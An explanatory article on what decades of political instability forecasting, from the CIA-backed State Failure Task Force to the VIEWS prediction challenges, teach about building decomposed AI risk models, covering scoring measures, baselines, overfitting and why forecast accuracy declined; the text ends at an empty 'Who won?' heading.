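# What political instability forecasting teaches about building decomposed AI risk models

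## What are instability forecasts and decomposed AI risk models?

A political instability forecast estimates the probability that a civil war, coup, regime collapse or campaign of mass killing will begin in a given country within a given period. Political scientists have made such forecasts with statistical models since the 1990s, largely because governments want warning early enough to act. To build a model, a researcher assembles decades of records on many countries, marks where and when instability began, and looks for the conditions that preceded it.

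A decomposed AI risk model estimates the probability of a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI), such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped design, or a loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they split it into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have occurred, and multiply the estimates.

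### The State Failure Task Force

In 1994 US Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states fail. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) responded by setting up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers. According to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*, the Task Force aimed to find the factors that distinguished states that had failed over the previous 40 years from states that had averted a crisis. Until then policymakers and intelligence agencies had relied mainly on specialists in particular countries. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, says the turn to statistics came about because these specialists had failed to predict major events. Goldstone, who served on the Task Force, also reports that many intelligence professionals were reluctant to use its models, which leave out leaders' motives and a country's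 history and culture.

The CIA funded and managed the work. Marshall (2008), in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, says the aim was to anticipate serious instability two years in advance. Marshall, a member of the group since 1998, blames its low public profile largely on the link with US intelligence. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, noted that the government also required the Task Force to leave the United States out of all its analyses. King and Zeng, who had no ties to the Task Force or the CIA, were the first to evaluate its work independently. They judged its data to be the best yet collected on the subject, but its claims of forecasting performance to be exaggerated.

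What counts as a failed state turned out to matter a great deal. On the narrowest definition, a complete collapse of central authority, Marshall could find only one failed state in the world in 2008, Somalia. A statistical model can learn very little from one case. The Task Force used a much broader definition, and its later name, the Political Instability Task Force, describes its subject better. In 2010 Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, set out the rules by which the group counted events:

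- A civil war, either ethnic or revolutionary, is a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It begins in the first year with 100 deaths.
- An adverse regime change is a sudden turn for the worse in a country's political institutions. Most cases are moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule, which the researchers recognised by a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale of autocracy and democracy. The collapse of a central government and the contested break-up of a federation also count.
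- A genocide or politicide is a sustained effort by a state or its agents to destroy a communal group or a political opposition.

These events tend to occur together. A coup may set off a civil war, and genocides almost always follow some other kind of instability. Goldstone and colleagues therefore counted events in the same country as one episode if they overlapped or were less than five years apart. They found 141 episodes worldwide between 1955 and 2003, about three a year. Roughly half combined several kinds of event. Of the rest, 44 were adverse regime changes, 25 were civil wars and one was a politicide.

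Counting rules like these determine how rare the event is. The Wilson Center's *Political Instability Task Force* summarises an earlier presentation in which members of the group spoke of more than 250 instances between 1955 and 2002. Much of the gap probably comes from the merging.

The group's public output has since declined. George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page records that the university housed the data and analysis until 2012, when Goldstone left the group. US government funding for the Polity scores, the main input to the 2010 model, ended on 29 February 2020. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the scores, says a Task Force consultant had by then written an algorithm to assign them automatically. According to Parus Analytics' *Political Instability Task Force Worldwide Atrocities Dataset*, a second dataset, on the deliberate killing of civilians,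 also stops in February 2020, and its compiler has suspended updates. The list of instability episodes on the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* runs to 2018. Neither organisation reports that the Task Force itself has closed.

Later systems make similar forecasts. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began in 2007 as a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and forecast rebellions and other crises from news reports that software had turned into data. VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Conflict Forecast, by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, estimates the risk of armed conflict from the topics that newspapers write about. The Early Warning Project, at the United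 States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing.

### How to score a forecast

The basic test for nearly all of these systems is whether the countries with high forecasts had more trouble than the countries with low ones. The table below shows an invented example, in which a researcher has built a model on data up to 2000 and used it to forecast instability in eight countries for 2001.

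| Country in 2001 | Forecast probability of an onset | Flagged as at risk (30% or more) | Onset occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | yes | yes |
| B | 45% | yes | no |
| C | 35% | yes | no |
| D | 25% | no | yes |
| E | 15% | no | no |
| F | 10% | no | no |
| G | 7% | no | no |
| H | 3% | no | no |

Each row is a *country-year*, one country observed in one year. An *onset* is the start of an instability event in a country that was stable before, so a country already at war in 2000 does not appear in the table. The *base rate* is the number of onsets per country-year, before considering the details of any particular case. The table has two onsets in eight country-years, or 25%, to keep it short. The real rate is far lower. Goldstone and colleagues had 141 onsets in about 7,500 country-years, or 1.9%. They could use only 117 of those onsets because the others lacked reliable data from two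 years earlier.

To turn probabilities into warnings, the researcher picks a threshold and flags every country at or above it. *Recall* is the share of actual onsets that the model flagged. The model flagged A and missed D, so recall is 50%. *Precision* is the share of flagged countries in which an onset followed, here one in three. Both depend on the threshold. With a 50% threshold, the model would flag only A, and precision would rise to 100% with recall unchanged. With a 10% threshold, it would flag both onsets but raise four false alarms.

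*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset case above a randomly chosen stable case. Two onsets and six stable countries make twelve pairs. A ranks above all six stable countries and D above four of them, so the model ranks ten of the twelve pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

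A model can rank countries well and still give bad probabilities. If the researcher halved every number in the second column, the countries' order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the average forecast would drop to 12.5% while onsets occurred in 25% of cases. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives 10%, about one in ten has an onset. Eight rows are far too few to check this, and when the event is rare, even several hundred may not be enough.

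Goldstone explains that the Task Force defines accuracy as the average of the share of onsets that the model flagged and the share of stable countries that it did not flag. In the table, these shares are 50% and 67%, so accuracy is about 58%. The "over 80%" accuracy often cited for the Task Force's model is also this kind of average, not the share of warnings that came true.

A model's score should also be compared with that of a *baseline model*, a deliberately simple forecast that a better model has to beat, such as "no change from last month". For example, a forecast that all eight countries will stay stable is right about six of them, while the model with its 30% threshold is right about only five. But the simple forecast has a recall of zero, so it would be useless as a warning. Which of the two looks better depends on the measure, and a developer who can choose the measure after seeing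 the results can make most models look good.

All of this assumes that the researcher had not seen the events of 2001 while building the model. An *in-sample* test uses data that went into building the model, and it overstates the model's accuracy because a flexible enough formula can fit chance patterns in past data as well as real regularities. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and it makes the model less accurate on new data. An *out-of-sample* test uses only data that was not used to build or fit the model. Such tests can go wrong through *leakage*, in which information from the test data, or from the future, gets into the model while researchers are still working on it. The safest check is a *live forecast*, which the forecaster publishes before anyone knows the outcome.

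### How a decomposed AI risk model works

An instability model like the Task Force's calculates a risk score directly from a country's characteristics, so the researchers do not need to describe how a war starts. They choose a handful of measurements, such as regime type and infant mortality rate, and use past onsets to estimate how much weight to give each one.

Analysts of AI risk have to describe exactly that. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, which is the source of the risk, to a harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to the steps. The arithmetic that joins the likelihoods is the product rule of probability. For three steps A, B and C it reads:

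P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an analyst estimates a 50% chance that somebody releases an AI system that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a 10% chance that somebody tries to use it for an attack if it is released, and a 20% chance that the attack succeeds if somebody tries. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or a 1% chance of a successful attack.

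Those numbers are invented, but the rule is a theorem that holds for any three events. Any doubts about a decomposed model therefore concern the analyst's choice of steps and the *component probabilities*, which are the probabilities given to each step on condition that the earlier steps have happened. A single cause, such as a government that has stopped enforcing its own rules, can make both the attempt and its success more likely. The steps then show *dependence*, and the probability of C has to be the one that applies once A and B have occurred. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such links.

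They also describe the whole practice as at an early stage. Most public attempts to estimate AI risk, they say, measure what an AI system can do, for instance by testing its knowledge or skill. These measurements are an input to a risk model, but they don't show who would misuse the system, against whom, and with what result. Demand for fuller models is growing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on signatory companies to model systemic risks.

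### Why compare them

Analysts of AI risk usually look to engineering and finance for lessons. Touzet and colleagues survey nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They don't include political instability, which in some respects resembles AI risk more closely. Civil wars and coups are rare and very harmful, and data on them are scarce. They also result from the choices of people who watch and react to one another, unlike the failure of a valve or a turbine blade. An AI catastrophe would probably also depend on such choices, by developers, governments and attackers, as well as on how the AI systems behave.

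This social character limits how accurate forecasts can be. Goldstone distinguishes a country's underlying instability from the event that sets off a crisis, such as an assassination or a rigged election. Very stable countries survive such shocks and very unstable ones succumb to almost any of them, so forecasts for both groups can be good. For countries in between, the outcome depends on whether a large enough shock occurs, which no model built on a country's general condition can predict. AI risk models probably face a similar limit, since an analyst may be able to judge how exposed a society is to an attack without being able to foresee the attacker.

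The main limit of the comparison is the lack of data on AI catastrophes. Political scientists have records of well over a hundred onsets of instability, spread over some 160 countries and half a century, so they can withhold ten years of events from a model and count how many it would have predicted. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and if the event in question is global, the whole world supplies only one observation a year. A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time if the risk were a constant 1% a year, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%.

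## Did the Political Instability Task Force model stay accurate?

The Task Force's 2010 model was less accurate after the decade used to test it, 1995–2004. Goldstone and colleagues found that 86% of that decade's onsets of instability occurred in the fifth of countries the model ranked most at risk. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the model and found that it performed relatively poorly in the more recent period.

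### How the model works

The model calculates a country's risk from four facts about it, all observed two years before the year of the forecast. Three of them are simple: the infant mortality rate relative to the world average, whether four or more neighbouring states have major armed conflicts, and whether the state practises a high level of political or economic discrimination against any minority. The remaining one is regime type, which Goldstone and colleagues measured in a new way. Earlier studies had mostly split countries into democracies and autocracies, or added a middle group that mixed very different systems. The Task Force members went back to two components of the Polity data, the openness of the contest for the top office and the competitiveness of political participation. With these they sorted countries into five types:

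- Full autocracies suppress participation and hold no real contest for the top office. North Korea and Saudi Arabia are examples.
- Partial autocracies either hold competitive national elections but tightly control participation, as South Africa did under apartheid, or allow a good deal of participation but no truly competitive election for the chief executive, as in Jordan.
- Partial democracies without factionalism choose their leader in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully fair or participation is not fully open.
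- Partial democracies with factionalism have the same flaws, and their national politics is also a winner-take-all fight between polarised blocs. Thailand before its 2006 coup is an example.
- Full democracies combine free and fair elections with open, well-established participation. Costa Rica and all the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, belong here.

To combine the four facts, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the probability of an onset, the model has the form

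log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a measurement of the country and each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimated from past onsets. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of an onset. For a rare event, the odds are almost the same as the probability. Since the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, their effects on the odds multiply. The table below shows the size of each effect as an odds ratio. The estimates come from a comparison of the 117 usable onsets with stable country-years from the same regions and years.

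| Predictor | Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial autocracy against full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Regime type | Partial democracy without factionalism against full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 18 |
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism against full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Regime type | Full democracy against full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10 |
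| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile against one at the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
| Neighbours | Armed conflict in four or more against fewer | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | Present against absent | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

A factional partial democracy that discriminates against a minority therefore has about 70 times the odds of instability of a full autocracy that does not, if the two countries are otherwise alike. The estimate for having wars in at least four neighbouring countries is very imprecise, because only 11 of the onsets occurred in countries in that position. More than half the countries in the world have fewer than four neighbours, so this predictor can never apply to them. The model also treats full autocracies as about the safest regimes, other things being equal, which became important in 2011.

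The researchers were surprised that the model could be so simple. They had expected to need a different model for each kind of instability, with many variables and interactions between them. They also found it robust. The results hardly changed when they drew a different random sample of stable country-years for comparison. Accuracy rose to about 85% on sub-Saharan Africa alone, and fell only to 75% when they used data from four years before an onset instead of two. But all these checks used the same half-century of events, so they could not show whether the model would stay accurate afterwards.

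### The published test

Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to forecast each of the next ten years. The procedure had four steps:

1. Remove everything after 1994 from the sample and estimate the weights from what is left.
2. Use each country's measurements from 1993 to rank all the countries by their risk of an onset in 1995. The ranking leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, countries less than two years old and countries where instability is already under way.
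3. Record where in this ranking the countries with actual onsets in 1995 stood.
4. Add the data for 1995, estimate the weights again, rank the countries for 1996 by their measurements from 1994, and continue in the same way up to 2004.

For these rankings the researchers also gave each world region its own term in the formula. They counted the top fifth of each year's ranking as a forecast of instability and the rest as a forecast of stability. Over the ten years, this gave 1,246 forecasts:

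| | Onset | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| Country in the top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 |
| Country in the lower four fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model placed 18 of the 21 onsets of instability in the top fifth of country-years by predicted risk, a recall of 86%, and left 81% of the stable country-years outside it. Fourteen of the onsets were in the top tenth, and none were in the lowest two fifths. The model also gave 233 false alarms, so only about one warning in 14 was correct.

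Unusually, the model did slightly better here than in the original sample, where it classified about 80% of onsets correctly. With only 21 onsets, the difference is one country and may mean nothing. The test was also less strict than it looks. The imaginary analyst of 1994 estimated the weights from past data only, but the researchers who chose the four predictors had studied the whole period up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from the data they used to build the model: three from 2004, and one from 2000 that they identified in a later update. The model placed three of those four in the top fifth, which is a good result, but four onsets are very few to judge a model by.

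### The 2019 retest

Goldstone and colleagues put their data and analysis script online, making it much easier for others to check the model. In *Making useful conflict predictions*, Kennedy (2015) compared the Task Force's statistical method with several alternatives and concluded that forecasters still had much to do, above all to reduce false alarms. Bowlsby and colleagues asked whether the model had stayed accurate.

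The years after 2004 are a stricter test of the model than the original one. An early version of the 2010 paper dates from 2006, so its approach was probably settled before most of the later events happened.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's predictive power had varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, which happened to be the period the published test covered. The model therefore did not go from decades of steady accuracy to sudden failure.

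Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 alone did not account for the later decline in the model's accuracy. The uprisings were a plausible explanation because they took place in autocracies, where the model's strongest warning sign, a factional partial democracy, cannot appear. They also spread from country to country after a street vendor in Tunisia set himself on fire, so the cases were not independent. One could therefore argue that the model's misses were a single piece of bad luck that no measurement of national conditions could have prevented.

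Public measures of state weakness gave little warning of the uprisings. *Estimating State Instability* (Margolis 2012), an article in a CIA journal, compared four public indices that rank countries by current fragility. From 2007 to 2010, these indices ranked at least 30 other countries, and sometimes more than 100, as more fragile than Tunisia, Egypt, Libya or Syria. The article still credited the Task Force model and two other government-sponsored models with success rates of about 80%, although the Task Force model's most accurate years had already passed. No member of the Task Force appears to have published a reply to the retest.

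### Why accuracy fell

The retest leaves four main possible explanations: errors in the data, drivers of instability that change over time, a model that was wrong from the start, and a choice of model that favoured the years used in the published test.

Data errors are the least convincing of these explanations. Goldstone wrote in 2008 that one should allow for errors of at least 5% in most country statistics, and that a model with several such inputs could be off by 10% or more. But the data also had errors before 2005, when the model did well, so errors could explain the decline only if they had grown. The discrimination data did get worse. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports that they have not been updated since 2009. But discrimination was the weakest of the four predictors, so outdated values probably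 moved few countries into or out of the top fifth.

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, but a logistic regression gives each predictor one weight, averaged over all the years in the data. If factional democracies were especially fragile in one period and autocracies in another, the average will be wrong for both. Refitting the model every year helps only slowly, because the data already contained well over a hundred onsets by 2005 and each new year added about two.

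Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, a forecast of armed conflict by Hegre and others and a forecast of nonviolent uprisings, which supports this explanation. If models of different events lose accuracy in similar ways, the cause is less likely to be a mistake peculiar to one of them. The retest was also not an attack by rivals, since its co-author Erica Chenoweth had built the uprisings model with Jay Ulfelder, a co-author of the Task Force model.

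The test decade also had a larger share of adverse regime changes, which the Task Force model had identified more reliably than civil wars in the original sample (88% against 80%). In the list of episodes that Goldstone and colleagues published, with their later additions, nine of the 21 onsets in the test decade were adverse regime changes without a war or mass killing, compared with 44 of 141 over the whole period from 1955 to 2003. Because the gap between 88% and 80% is small, the change in mix can have raised the model's score in that decade only a little.

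Baillie and colleagues ran a further test with a newer model. An algorithm added predictors from a long list, one at a time, until adding another brought no clear improvement. It selected regime type in the Task Force's five categories, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. They based this selection on forecasts from 1975–1999, then tested the model on held-out data from 2000–2015. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.02 for one-year forecasts. Their one-year model's score fell from 0.108 in the earlier period to 0.078 in the later one, and their two-year model's score fell from 0.115 to 0.084.

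Regime type and infant mortality therefore still had some predictive value after 2000, at least in combination with the third predictor. Baillie and colleagues take the result as a sign that their models are not overfitted, because the new scores lie within the range they expected. For the one-year model, though, that range was 0.04 to 0.18, so a score less than half the original would also have fallen within it. Their test period also begins with several years when the Task Force model still performed well, which may hide a sharper decline later.

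They also varied the amount of past data used for fitting. About 16 or 17 years gave the best results, and adding more years did not help. This is only weak evidence that relationships from the 1960s no longer held in the 1990s, since a model with three predictors may not need many more years of data even if the relationships stay the same.

Goldstone and colleagues counted 35 onsets of instability in 1965–1974 but only 17 in 1995–2003, and Baillie and colleagues found that their models tended to predict too many onsets among the countries at highest risk. A model fitted to a more violent period will give probabilities that are too high. But if risk falls by the same proportion everywhere, the decline alone will worsen the model's calibration without making it rank countries less well.

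The model may also have been misspecified, meaning it left out something important or combined its inputs in the wrong way. This is hard to distinguish from a change in the drivers of instability. Baillie and colleagues mention the suggestion that mobile phones and social media helped cause the Arab uprisings. If so, they could count as a new driver or as a missing variable. Either way, an analyst in 2003 could hardly have included them, because there were no past onsets from which to estimate their weight.

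Infant mortality raises a related difficulty. Baillie and colleagues think the rate is probably a proxy for something broader, such as how well a country meets basic human needs, and it is closely correlated with life expectancy. A proxy works only as long as it moves together with the thing it represents. A health campaign could lower infant mortality without making the government more secure, and the model would then rate the country as safer than it is.

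The strongest criticism of the model concerns its measure of factionalism. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that Polity's coders considered low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when deciding whether a country was factional, so the model might have been forecasting violence from violence that had already begun. Goldstone and colleagues answered by adding direct measures of civil violence and protest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, so it probably did not just reflect existing unrest. They did not show that the factional category would work equally well elsewhere. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) adapted the model to forecast the irregular removal of leaders and found that the category performed worse than Polity's plain measure of the competitiveness of participation.

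A better formula for the same inputs would probably not have helped much. Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks, which can fit almost any relationship between inputs and outcome, but the networks' forecasts were not substantially better. Ulfelder later reported on a tournament between several statistical techniques for forecasting political change. In a passage quoted by The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog, he wrote that most techniques gave similar forecasts when forecasters had the same knowledge and data. He added that the techniques were generally good at separating high-risk from low-risk cases two years ahead, but "none was very precise".

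The peak in 1995–2004 suggests that the choice of model also contributed. Goldstone and colleagues tested many variables in many combinations and kept those that best separated unstable from stable countries. For example, they tried several ways of counting wars in neighbouring states and chose a threshold of four because it made the whole model most accurate. Each such choice is reasonable, but making many of them raises the risk of overfitting, and 17 of the 21 onsets in the test were part of the data used to make them.

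This makes the published 86% too high, but it does not fully explain the peak. The researchers chose their predictors using data from 1955 to 2003, so hindsight should have improved the model's score in every decade. It could have produced a peak in 1995–2004 only if they had compared several models on that decade in particular and published the best one. Their article describes no such comparison and presents the test as a final check. It is at least as likely that those years were unusually easy to predict with a model built around factional democracies, and that hindsight raised the score a little further. The test decade had only 21 onsets, too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

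Whether the model stayed accurate also affects what we can learn from it about the causes of instability. Goldstone and colleagues inferred from its success that political institutions matter more than economic conditions, demography or geography, and urged other scholars to shift their attention to institutions. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against using forecasting results in this way to support or reject a theory. If the Task Force could have tested the model on more recent years instead, the same four variables would have looked like weaker evidence for the importance of institutions.

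## Do later conflict forecasting systems beat simple baselines?

Some later systems beat simple baselines, but the margins are small and depend on the measure. The evidence is better than it is for the Task Force model, because several teams have published forecasts before anyone knew the outcome and then compared them with events. The hardest baseline to beat has been a country's own recent record of violence.

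That record helps only with forecasting that a war already under way will continue, which is fairly easy because most wars outlast the next few months. Forecasting that a war will begin in a country at peace is much harder. Someone who always predicts that each country will stay as it is, at war or at peace, will be right nearly all the time but will miss every new war. Most published scores mix the two tasks, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can give early warning.

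### Forecasts for 2010 to 2050

In 2011 researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published the probability of internal armed conflict in every country for every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the model. It puts each country-year into one of three states: no conflict, minor conflict, or major conflict, which kills at least 1,000 people in a year. The researchers used data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely a country is to move from one state to another, given its population, infant mortality, education, age structure, oil production, ethnic make-up, conflict history and neighbours.

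A forecast for 2040 also depends on which wars break out in the 2020s and 2030s, so the researchers simulated the years in between. PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*, the project's web page, sets out the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Calculate each country's probability of conflict in the first year.
2. Draw at random, using those probabilities, which countries have a conflict that year.
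3. Update the data. A simulated war enters the country's own history and raises the risk for its neighbours, while outside projections supply future population and education levels.
4. Repeat the first three steps for each year up to 2050.
5. Run the whole simulation many times and count how often each country is in conflict in each year.

Before publication, the team fitted the model to data from 1970–2000 and tested it on 2007–2009, where it reached an AUROC of 0.937. A decade later, *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the live forecasts with what had happened up to 2018. The table shows the results of both tests, with false alarms as a share of the cases without conflict.

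| | Test before publication (2007–2009) | Live forecasts (2010–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with a 50% threshold | 63% | 30% |
| False alarms with a 50% threshold | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Recall with a 30% threshold | 79% | nearly 70% |
| False alarms with a 30% threshold | 8.5% | 3.5% |

The comparison is rough because the earlier test used only forecasts made seven to nine years ahead, but recall and false alarms both fell at both thresholds. A more likely explanation than worse ranking of countries is that the model's probabilities were too low nearly everywhere, so fewer countries reached the threshold, whether or not they went on to have a conflict. Worse ranking alone should have raised false alarms as recall fell.

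Nygård and Hegre, who were evaluating their own model, call the results grounds for optimism. The model separated countries that have civil wars from countries that never do. But the recall figures cover continuing wars as well as new ones, and a country at war in 2009 was an easy case for 2010. The model's record on changes is mixed. It correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka, and it identified most of the minor conflicts that later became major ones. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011 because it had no input that could register a political upheaval. Nygård and colleagues also found that it often predicted that a war would come but not when. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (2021), the academic version of the evaluation, adds that the model did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones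 and failed to predict some broad regional shifts.

In the best-known forecast, which covered the whole world, Hegre and colleagues expected the share of countries with an internal armed conflict to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, with a particularly strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa. Instead, wars broke out in that region, in Libya and Syria. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose counts most of these systems try to predict, recorded falling deaths from 2014 to 2019 in state-based conflicts, which are those with a government on at least one side. Deaths in these conflicts then rose about fourfold between 2020 and 2022, according to figures in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025).

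Deaths are an imperfect check on a forecast of how many countries will be in conflict, because two very deadly wars can multiply the world's death toll while hardly changing the share of countries in conflict. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for much of the rise in deaths. Also, if the forecast decline were steady, the share would have fallen only to about 12% by 2025. The worldwide forecast could therefore still prove right, but the rise in deaths shows that a government can learn little from it about how much violence to expect.

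### How VIEWS works

Hegre also leads VIEWS, which forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict, where, and in which month. VIEWS publishes its forecasts and code. Outsiders could not follow the record of ICEWS, the earlier American system, in the same way because it made its forecasts for US military commands. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, names the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of VIEWS, but adds that the team rarely learns how they use the forecasts.

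VIEWS makes monthly forecasts up to 36 months ahead, both for whole countries and for the cells of a grid that divides the land into squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. Its inputs include past violence and national statistics on matters such as literacy, employment and women's political power. VIEWS is an ensemble, meaning it runs several models of the same outcome and combines their forecasts, so errors that the models do not share partly cancel out.

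Earlier versions of VIEWS gave the probability of conflict. *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) presented a model that predicts the number of deaths instead, which is more useful to an aid agency but harder to get right. When PRIO published a forecast of about 28,300 battle deaths for Ukraine in 2026, UCDP had already recorded 59,600 for 2025. According to the press release on ReliefWeb, the model allows for the possibility that the war ends, and its forecasts "tend to err on the conservative side".

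### The first competition

In 2020 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to a forecasting competition. The organisers asked for forecasts of the *change* in the number of deaths, not the level, to keep the easy task from dominating the results. Contestants had until the end of September 2020 to submit forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021. They also submitted forecasts for 2017–2019, for which the outcomes were already known.

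The baseline always predicted no change, so it couldn't warn of an outbreak. Hegre and colleagues report that it still beat most contest entries on common measures of accuracy, and that even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, for example, began in the second month of the contest and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month.

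*The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022), an earlier account by the organisers, sounds more favourable. It reported that models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline model. The difference comes largely from the choice of baseline and measure. At country level, every entry beat a benchmark model that the organisers had built, but none beat the no-change forecast on a score that penalised errors in both the direction and the size of change. At grid-cell level, a few entries beat the no-change forecast on that score.

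A forecast of no change is hard to beat because it is so often exactly right. In most months, most countries have no conflict deaths. A model that predicts a small rise in deaths in every risky country will be slightly wrong many times for each outbreak it anticipates. Whether those errors are worth accepting depends on how harmful it is to miss a war, which standard error measures do not account for.

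Vesco and colleagues combined the competition's entries into one ensemble, which forecast significantly better than the average entry and about as well as the best single entries. They also found that models that captured how violence tends to recur and cluster in space did particularly well, even with few predictors.

### The 2023/24 challenge

For the next contest, the organisers changed the question again and asked for full probability distributions, submitted as up to 1,000 possible death tolls for each place and month. A single forecast of ten deaths may mean that about ten people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills 1,000, and a government would prepare for these in different ways. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. Their methods ranged from simple summaries of past death tolls to the type of neural network used in language models,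 and some entries split the task into stages.

The teams submitted their final forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 in late June 2024, using data up to April. Because one year gives a noisy result, they also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast *F* and an actual death toll *y*, it is

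CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths. The second term is what a perfect forecast would give: 0 for every *x* below the actual toll and 1 from there on. The score adds up the squared gaps between the two, so lower is better. Probability placed far from the actual toll raises the score more than probability placed close to it. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

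Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

If nobody dies, the more confident forecast has put 10% of its probability 101 deaths away from the outcome, for a penalty of 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. Its average penalty is 41.4 if both outcomes are equally common, which is worse than the other forecast's, but falls to about 9.1 if nine months in ten are peaceful, which is much better. In the real data, 87% of country-months between 1990 and 2023 had no deaths.

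The organisers compared the entries with several benchmarks that require almost no modelling. The most important uses a place's own history. It takes the death tolls of the last twelve months for which data exist and treats each as equally likely to occur in any month of the coming year. The organisers, who call it "conflictology", added it on the advice of the scoring committee after the contest had begun. One team, Drauz and Becker, had already entered a model that worked in much the same way. These are the benchmarks' CRPS values for countries:

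| Benchmark | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 87.3 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last observed month continues | 20.2 | 9.5 | 23.7 | 85.6 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Country's own last twelve months | 14.5 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 76.9 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from anywhere in the past 20 years | 23.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 | 86.6 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

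The top row also shows how violent each year was, because the score of an all-zero forecast equals the average number of deaths per country-month. Forecasts based on each country's recent history work well until a war starts or suddenly grows. In 2019, when wars mostly carried on as before, they had 60% less error than the all-zero forecast. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the worst fighting in Ethiopia, they did slightly worse than the all-zero forecast.

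Forecasting that the last month's deaths will continue can also fail when a war ends. This forecast scored 679 for 2023, although actual deaths averaged only 53.5 per country-month, so it must have predicted far too many. The likely cause is Ethiopia, where fighting peaked in October 2022, the last month of data, and a truce ended most of it in November. The twelve-month benchmark did much better because it used October's deaths as only one of twelve possible outcomes.

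### Who won?

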